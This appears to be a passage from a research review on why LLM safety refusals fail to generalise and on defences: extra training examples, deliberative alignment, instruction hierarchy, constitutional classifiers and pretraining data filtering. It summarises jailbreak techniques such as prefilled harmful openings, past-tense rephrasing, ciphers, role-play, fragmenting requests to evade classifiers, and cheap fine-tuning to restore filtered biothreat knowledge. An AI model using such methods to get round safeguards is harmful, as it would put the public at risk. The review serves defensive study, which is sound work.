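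This selective effect suggests that the earlier layers carry a warning signal, which text triggers more strongly than images do. Xiao and colleagues refined the signal to reduce its effect on harmless inputs, and report that the refined version improved safety on several benchmarks while keeping the models useful. However, the layer-by-layer results measure only how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal, not how harmful the full answer is.

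### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. A model that begins by refusing will usually continue to refuse, but if an attacker can make the answer begin with agreement, the model often gives harmful content. Even a base model, which has had no safety training, tends to keep refusing if it is given the opening of a refusal.

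In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how far the trained Llama 3.1 8B differed from its base model on harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to 0.5 later. The researchers argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything that follows.

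Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a different reason, which is that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict from its opening. They assume that for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε:

**p( y_(t+1) | x, y_1 … y_t ) > 1 − ε, for all t > t_c**

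Here x is the request and y_1 … y_t are the answer's first t tokens. Their first proposition is that after t_c, small changes to the model's parameters θ barely affect its next-token probabilities:

**‖ ∇_θ p( · | x, y_1 … y_t ) ‖ < C · √(2ε)**

C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the network's raw scores for each token. The result holds because the function that turns scores into probabilities flattens out as one probability approaches 1. If ε is 0.005, the resulting limit is a tenth of C.

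The second proposition is that most of the training gradient therefore comes from positions up to t_c, in both SFT and DPO. For SFT on a single refusal, the gradient of the loss L is:

**∇_θ L = − Σ ∇_θ p_t / p_t**

The sum runs over positions in the refusal, and p_t is the probability of the correct next token after t tokens. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01. The training signal on that word's score is proportional to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. For a later word with a probability of 0.995, the signal is proportional to only 0.005.

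Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to repeated training steps, as long as the total change to the model is small. But in the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token leveled off at around 0.5, far from the near-certainty they assume. With ε at 0.5, the first proposition's limit is C, which is no tighter than a limit that holds for any model. They accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. The mathematics explains why training might favor early tokens, but doesn't prove that real safety training must be shallow.

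After ordinary refusal training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 76.6% of the time when researchers inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Training it to recover from harmful openings cut the attack success rate to 3.8% for those openings, but only to 18.4% for passages inserted later in the answer. Refusal learned at one position carried over only partly to others, as may also happen between languages. This attack requires control over the model's partial answer, which anyone running an open-weight model has but someone using an ordinary chat window normally doesn't.

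Shallow alignment also helps explain why a weak refusal signal at the end of a request is so damaging. If the signal fails to start a refusal, the model may not stop later, because it has had little training in stopping partway through a harmful answer.

### Missing safety data or a flawed representation?

One explanation for a failure, mismatched generalization, is that the safety data didn't cover the input. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks also exploit flaws in how models represent inputs. If so, a jailbreak that works on one model should tend to work on others with similar representations.

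One study tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. It measured the similarity of two models' representations by how often both models placed the same harmless prompts close together. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model always transferred fairly well to very similar models, but transfer between less similar models varied widely.

They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using the first model's own refusals to preserve its safety. In one case, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it had copied.

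This is evidence that representations matter, but it doesn't rule out missing safety data, because similar models may have had similar safety training with the same gaps. The imitation experiment avoids some of this problem, but copying another model's answers can change behavior in ways that the similarity score doesn't capture. The later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, changed "causally" to "systematically" in the abstract's claim that similarity increases transfer. It also reports that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues suggest that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models, so shared representations explain some failures across input forms better than others.

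In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks applied directly to one language model's internal representations broke that model's safeguards but failed on other models. This result and that of Angell and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because two models can place the same prompts close together while using different directions to represent them, much as two maps can show the same towns with north pointing different ways. An activation change designed for one model would then represent something different in the other.

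The two explanations predict different effects from adding safety examples in an input form where refusal fails. If the model already separates harmful from harmless requests in that form, a modest number of examples should teach it to refuse the harmful ones without making it refuse many harmless ones. If harmful and harmless requests overlap in the model's representation, refusals of both should rise together until training changes that representation. Researchers could measure the separation before training and check whether it predicts the result.

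A stronger test would train models with different pretraining on the same safety data, and train copies of one pretrained model on different safety data. Mismatched generalization would be the better explanation if failures varied with the safety data, while variation with pretraining would suggest that the cause is in the representation. RefusEU varied the languages of the safety data but tested only two base models, and the structural safety study compared finished models whose safety data outsiders could not inspect.

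Each explanation may be correct for different inputs, or both for the same one. A language that is rare in pretraining is likely to have both a weaker representation and fewer safety examples. In cross-modal drift, the model likewise sometimes overlooked the danger and sometimes described it without refusing.

### Limits of experiments on small open models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights and larger models are expensive to study. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but caution that the results may not hold for larger or proprietary ones. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat these experiments on closed models, and a deployed product may also include safety classifiers that a change to the model's activations would not affect.

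Changing activations can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. If removing a direction stops refusals, that doesn't prove that the model fails to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba or in an image for the same reason. Researchers also have to check that the direction is weak when the model fails to refuse the natural input, and that restoring it makes the model refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones.

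Arditi and colleagues studied how one jailbreak, a string of characters added to harmful requests, affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. The string suppressed that direction almost to the level seen on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. It also shifted the model's attention away from the harmful request. These results link an actual jailbreak to the internal mechanism, but only for one string and one small model.

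## Tests of broader defences: more examples, general principles and separate classifiers

When refusals fail in some input form, whatever the cause, developers could add training examples in that form, teach the model a principle that applies in every form, or train a separate classifier to catch what the model misses. Some critics argue that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model.

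### Adding examples: the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) measured both the benefit and the drawback of adding training examples. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 harmful requests 20 times as a question about how people did such things in the past. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the 20 versions drew a harmful answer.

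According to a GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests and to 88% of the same requests rephrased in the past tense, with up to 20 tries each. The past-tense figure was 65% and 73% according to two other judges. A single past-tense try, which is the fairer comparison, succeeded 57% of the time. Switching from direct requests to 20 past-tense tries raised the rate from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B, which ran with a protective system prompt.

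Rewriting the requests in the future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the past tense's effect on GPT-4o probably comes from rewording in general. The past tense slightly changes the meaning of a request as well as its form, because asking how people once did something can be a history question. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusals carry over between languages because models represent languages similarly, whereas different tenses need different representations. They did not measure these representations.

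To close the gap, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied their share of the training data by adding between about 900 and 19,000 ordinary conversations. The table gives the ASR over 20 past-tense tries and the share of harmless requests on sensitive topics that the model declined.

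| Share of refusals in the training data | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked, but eliminating the harmful answers also made the model decline at least 22% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off. They matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic rather than tense, so it's unclear whether the repaired model could still answer ordinary questions about the history of crime or war.

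*How I Aligned Your Model* evaluates models in 59 languages, using both translated prompts and prompts adapted to local culture. The adapted prompts raised the attack success rate for one model, Apertus-8B, in all eight example languages, but lowered it in most languages for three other leading models. On one of two test sets, paraphrasing the prompts raised the failure rates of all seven models in the study by up to 3.7%. Covering a language therefore involves including different phrasings of a request, as well as translating a fixed list.

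### Can examples cover combinations of forms?

An attacker can also combine forms. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 transformations, such as translations, encodings and changes of tense. There are 380 ways to apply two different ones in sequence, 6,840 to apply three, and about 1.9 million to apply five. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that a model can learn to resist each technique separately but still fail when an attacker combines them, and that no training set could include every combination. Their experiment adds little to the argument because it used only 70 prompts and one small model, gpt-oss-20b.

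*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that declined a request in one language but responded differently when the task involved translating between English and Japanese. The paper suggests that the safety data may have included examples in each language but none that mixed them.

There are too many combinations of transformations for developers to list. This would be a decisive objection to training on more examples if a model learned nothing about one combination from examples of another. But if training on some transformations also protects against others, developers can leave many out. Attackers also gain nothing from a combination too complicated for the model to follow.

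### Teaching the safety policy

A rule about content should apply to any input form that the model can read. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer, to recall its safety policy and apply it:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It added the relevant parts of the safety policy to each prompt and collected answers whose reasoning referred to them.
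3. It deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that the model learned both the policy and how to apply it.
4. It continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the policy.

Reflection AI later trained Beam in a similar way.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and was more willing to answer harmless requests. OpenAI also tested the method on languages and encodings left out of the safety training, and reports "strong generalization" to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data.

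In one published example, o1 received a request in a letter-substitution cipher, decoded it in its reasoning, recognized that the user wanted help hiding from the police, and refused. This suggests that a cipher may not get around a model's safety training if the model first restates the request in plain English. The rewriting guardrail of Broomfield and colleagues uses the same idea but restates the request in a separate step.

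Over 20 tries, past-tense requests drew harmful answers from o1-mini 84% of the time and from o1-preview 78% of the time, according to the GPT-4 judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in the successful attacks, summaries of the reasoning often mentioned possible harm, but the models answered anyway because the question was about the past. Decoding doesn't fix this weakness, because the models had understood the requests but misjudged them. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much, so the success rates overstate the danger. OpenAI's separate input filters blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

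Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, considers the method good at making models follow a stated content policy, but points out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason this way. Attackers can now target the reasoning, for example by supplying an excuse that the policy seems to allow.

### Teaching which instructions take priority

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tried to teach a more abstract principle, based on an instruction's source rather than its content. In OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", the system message ranks highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, the user, and tools such as web search. The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with those ranked above it. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should keep the PIN secret.

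The training tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that a short program could grade the answers. For each task, an attacking model without safeguards wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded GPT-5 Mini for obeying the higher-ranked instruction. Because the attacking model adapted its messages to GPT-5 Mini's current weaknesses, the training didn't depend on a fixed list of attacks.

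OpenAI then paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training, with a bonus for success. In one condition, a second copy of the trained model also checked each answer and blocked violations.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

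The trained model failed much less often, even though people tried harder to break it. The monitor's extra benefit is less certain because it amounts to about 12 fewer broken tasks.

These attackers were trying to make the model break simple rules, not to obtain dangerous information, so the evidence on misuse comes from a separate set of difficult safety conversations. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, the trained model behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original, and remained about as helpful. A principle learned from harmless tasks therefore improved safety, but the model still needs a written policy that specifies what to refuse.

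The training also included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that isn't confidential, and penalized the model for refusing them. Without these tasks, the average safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

A persistent attacker can still get past the trained model's defences. Guo and colleagues held the model fixed and used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack it. The attacking model's success rate started low and gradually rose, but it rose more slowly when the monitor was added. The hierarchy also gives little protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model writes the system message.

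### Practice with trick questions

Practice at noticing hidden problems might also help a model notice hidden harm. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 "cunning" questions, which have an obvious but mistaken answer. The questions were based on posts from a Chinese online forum. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Walking seems sensible for such a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed.

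The researchers trained three open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, a frozen copy of the model received a hint about the trap. The model being trained answered without the hint and learned to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gave to each token of that answer. Some models then received ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless but sensitive requests, with no jailbreaks. The table shows the share of unsafe or controversial answers on WildJailbreak, one of three jailbreak tests.

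| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Cunning questions | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Safety examples | 83% | 74% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 53% | 41% |

Across all three tests, putting the cunning questions before the safety examples lowered the rate by an average of 12 percentage points compared with safety examples alone. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.8 to 2 points. The improvement was much smaller when Wang and colleagues started with a stronger safety method. That method alone brought the average rate down to 17.4%, and adding cunning questions reduced it to 15.1% but made two of the nine results worse.

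The study doesn't establish that the trick questions themselves caused the improvement. It has no comparison models trained on ordinary questions by the same method, and just under 1% of the cunning examples concerned safety. Each model was also trained only once per setup, so small differences could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues offer a theory of when such training should transfer. It assumes that a disguise changes superficial features of a request but not its meaning. In simplified notation, the average change in the model's internal representation is limited by:

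**change ≤ ρ · ( c · cos φ + L · sin φ )**

Here ρ is the size of the superficial change. The angle φ is 0° if training covered changes in that direction and 90° if it covered none of them. c is small if the model learned to ignore the changes it was trained on, and L is its sensitivity to other changes. If ρ and L are 1 and c is 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at 0°, 0.59 at 30° and 1 at 90°. A fairly small departure from the training data can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably. *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly argues that dividing tests into those inside and outside the training distribution is too crude, because how far outside they are matters too.

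Wang and colleagues didn't measure these quantities in real models, and their analysis of the models' written reasoning only partly fits the theory. After safety training, the models that had practiced on cunning questions were hardly better at identifying the aim of a disguised request. But they were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to base the response on a safety rule before they began planning harmful help. The training seems to have changed how the models acted on what they understood more than it improved their understanding of disguised requests.

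Broader character training has also had mixed results. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. Those benchmarks mostly measured the model's own conduct, including deception and flattery, rather than resistance to misuse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about well-behaved AI faded as the tests became less like the training data.

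### Training a separate classifier on many forms

A separate classifier can learn from many input forms without changing how the model itself answers. Anthropic took this route after preliminary experiments in which fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over, for example from text to code. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trained its classifiers:

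1. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind.
3. The researchers translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes.
4. Another model generated new attacks to add to the data.
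5. The researchers trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs.

After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. To limit over-refusal, the training data also included many harmless requests.

In automated tests with jailbreaks held out of training, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally improved detection of held-out attacks. This weakens the argument from combinations, because what the classifiers learned also applied to forms they had not been trained on. The system increased compute use by 23.7% and raised refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably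 for questions about chemistry.

Anthropic had tested an earlier prototype in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a method that got it to answer all ten with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too restrictive for normal use.

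In a blog post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, Willison (2025) objected that a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports did contain answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But real steps aren't independent, and an attacker could combine several jailbreaks or find missing information elsewhere.

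In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week and challenged people to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones, even though Anthropic had trained the classifiers on varied forms of input. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

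### Checking requests and answers together

Later testing found two weaknesses in having separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

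Such disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in plain form, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Many combinations of forms may therefore worsen the model's answers too much to be worth using, although a better disguise could preserve more of its ability.

Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so the researchers added a cheap first check. In the final version, this is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the protected model already computes:

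**probability of harm = σ( w · a + b )**

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is again the logistic function. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combined their scores, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. In tests, the probe and the second classifier made the same errors less often than two ordinary classifiers did, so the combination missed fewer attacks. The probe depends on the model representing harmful and harmless requests differently, so it may be weaker in languages where those representations overlap.

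The table compares four versions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
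| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is fairly good evidence that reading requests and answers together helps, although the protected models and bounty rules also changed. The evidence that the final version is the safest is weaker, because even at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time.

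The efficiency gains are clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% figure is based on the 0.38% rate reported in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the newer paper's own version of the original system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

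Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the earlier bounty program for the two-stage version also found none, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no amount of training can make a model safe against misuse, because whether an answer is harmful usually depends on its context. A persuasive email with a link could be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the model that writes it has no information about where the link will lead or who will receive it. They conclude that defences should be mainly outside the model, for example in the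 filters that email providers use to catch fraud.

Context matters less for some other harms. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous almost regardless of who asks for them, so a classifier can block them with few mistakes on ordinary traffic. But even with weapons the boundary isn't always clear. In the bug bounty, some of the most successful participants rephrased harmful questions as innocent ones, and it was hard to distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions in grading.

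The experiments partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of red-team prompts, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them without safety training, 14% with it, and 0.5% with both classifiers added. Safety training made little difference here, but participants had written these prompts to get past the safeguards, often by making them look harmless. The exchange classifier also did better with more context. However, a classifier can check only the conversation, not what the user does with the answer.

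Training a model can still improve safety without guaranteeing it. In the IH-Challenge experiment, training alone cut the share of tasks that people could break by about two-thirds. Shida and colleagues conclude only that training alone is not enough.

Outside defences also need someone who can intervene. Email providers can block a fraudulent message, and sellers can refuse to supply dangerous chemicals, but it's harder to stop someone who already has the materials and lacks only the knowledge.

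### How the proposals compare

| Defense | Coverage | Over-refusal | Main cost | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Strong for practiced forms, uncertain for new combinations | Rose from 3% to 22% or more when past-tense attacks nearly stopped | New data for each form | Comes with the model, but retraining can remove it |
| General principles | Some transfer to new attacks, with gaps such as the past tense | Depends on including harmless examples in training | Extra training, and sometimes longer reasoning | Comes with the model, but retraining can remove it |
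| Separate classifiers | Many forms, but only the chosen subjects | 0.05% of ordinary traffic | About 1% more computing in the latest version | Anyone running the model can leave them out |
| Defenses outside the AI system | Any model or tool, but only harms that someone can intercept | Doesn't affect the model's answers, but can block legitimate activity | Falls on others, such as email providers | Still work |

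The over-refusal figures are not directly comparable, because the 22% covers harmless requests on sensitive topics and the 0.05% covers all traffic, most of which is unrelated to forbidden subjects. The classifiers' low rate also depends on their narrow scope. Extending them to fraud or hacking, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal, would probably cause more mistakes.

A company that runs its own model can combine these defences. Anthropic also uses classifiers with its later model Claude Fable 5. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. They can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but only people who want the protection will use it.

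## Data filtering experiments: removing knowledge instead of training refusals

Training a model to refuse a request leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and the same request in another input form may still elicit it. Data filtering aims to keep the model from learning that knowledge at all. If a model never learned a fact, translating or encoding the question won't elicit it. One assumption of the theorems about harmful behavior that remains after training would also no longer hold.

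*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can undo refusals in open-weight models, usually within a few hundred parameter updates. Filtering is therefore more important for these models than for closed ones. Someone retraining a filtered model has to find the missing material and teach it, whereas undoing refusals only requires changing how a model responds to what it already knows. Missing knowledge is one of the few protections a developer can build into the weights themselves.

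### Training a model without biothreat knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues ran the fullest test of this idea. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material about dangerous biology removed. To avoid handling real weapons information, they used proxy subjects such as viral genetics, which are close to bioweapons research but fairly harmless by themselves.

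Their full filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the proxy subjects. A simple text search then looked for these terms in the training data, and documents with fewer than two of them stayed in. This cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the remaining ones and removed those that seemed to contain the proxy knowledge.

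Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. But of the two filtered versions in the main comparison, only the "weak" one used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens. For the rest of the data in both versions, the researchers deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The main results therefore come mostly from this crude filter, which also discarded plenty of harmless science.

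To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public four-option multiple-choice test of the proxy subjects. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, leaving 868. They built a second test of 1,076 questions that compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer without showing it the options.

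The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The unfiltered model didn't know much biology either. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, only slightly above the score from always picking the longest answer. Leading models train on far more text. Beam's corpus, for example, is about 43 times as large, so a filter that missed the same share of the same kind of material would leave about 43 times as much of it in the training data.

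### Absent and suppressed knowledge under retraining

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal representations of dangerous subjects while leaving other representations alone. A stronger version also disturbs the model's activations during training to draw out any remaining dangerous knowledge and train against it.

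Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well as long as nobody altered the models. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave lower scores on the test without answer options. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the proxy documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

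In a milder test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text instead of biothreat documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the proxy subjects didn't change. Text that doesn't cover a subject can't teach it, so the knowledge that came back in the circuit-broken models must have been there all along. This is the best evidence that safeguards added after training suppress knowledge, while filtering can keep a model from acquiring it.

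Teaching the model false information worked less well. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added the altered documents to the last phase of training. This often raised scores on the proxy test instead of lowering them, perhaps because even wrong biology made the model more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

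Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests of safeguards, but well within what an attacker could afford. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if a suitable dataset is available. Getting that dataset may be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material could take more expertise than collecting a harmless proxy.

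In some later experiments, filtering was much easier to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical fifth of their web text and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then measured how much medical text it took for a filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a single book and 3,000 times less than the text used in *Deep Ignorance*.

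Much of this gap probably comes from the studies measuring different things. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but answering a question about a particular virus requires knowing the fact itself. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also measured prediction of medical papers, and found that undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing unlearning done after pretraining. This is again far from the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies also differ in subject and model size, so the 100,000 tokens are poor evidence of what it would take to restore usable expertise.

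Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text:

**ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(kept text)**

**suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text)**

θ is the model's parameters, η is the step size, and L is the error in predicting the next token. The first step reduces the error on the kept text. The second increases the error on medical text, and c sets the strength of this second step. The table shows the results for the largest model. The last column gives the increase in error on biology questions, compared with a model trained on everything.

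| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Increase in biology error |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Removing individual words and phrases | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Removing documents, with suppression steps | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Suppression made filtering about 20 times harder to undo in this model, compared with three times in the smallest model (113 million parameters). The trend is encouraging, though the largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others. But 2 million tokens is only about 20 books.

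### Filtering in biological models

Developers of biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text, often publish the weights and rely on data filtering to limit misuse. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore mainly affected performance on viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size.

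The effect of filtering was not durable. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant sequences are public, so attackers would not face the data shortage that might protect a language model. The researchers also found that learning about one family of viruses taught the models little about others, which they take as a reason to control access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models.

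*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, the model could predict sequences from a virus species closely related to those in the fine-tuning data but not included in it. Transfer to more distant relatives was weak even after much longer training.

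They also found that, without any fine-tuning, a linear probe on Evo 2's activations predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering. The probe was trained on 5,600 laboratory measurements, so some of the knowledge came from those. The rest must have come from Evo 2's general grasp of biology, which it learned from data the filter allowed. A filtered model can therefore lack specific facts but still have most of the understanding needed to learn them quickly.

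These tests measure how well models predict sequences and mutations, and nobody has worked out how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

### What filters miss, and what they take away

A filter has to recognize dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the material it targeted, but only 44% of what it removed belonged to that target, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. A list of English key terms would miss the same facts in Czech or on a scanned page, and O'Brien and colleagues count the many languages of web text among the difficulties of filtering. Their models handled only text. Filtering removes the need for a refusal that works in every input form, but the filter has to recognize dangerous material in every form the training data contains.

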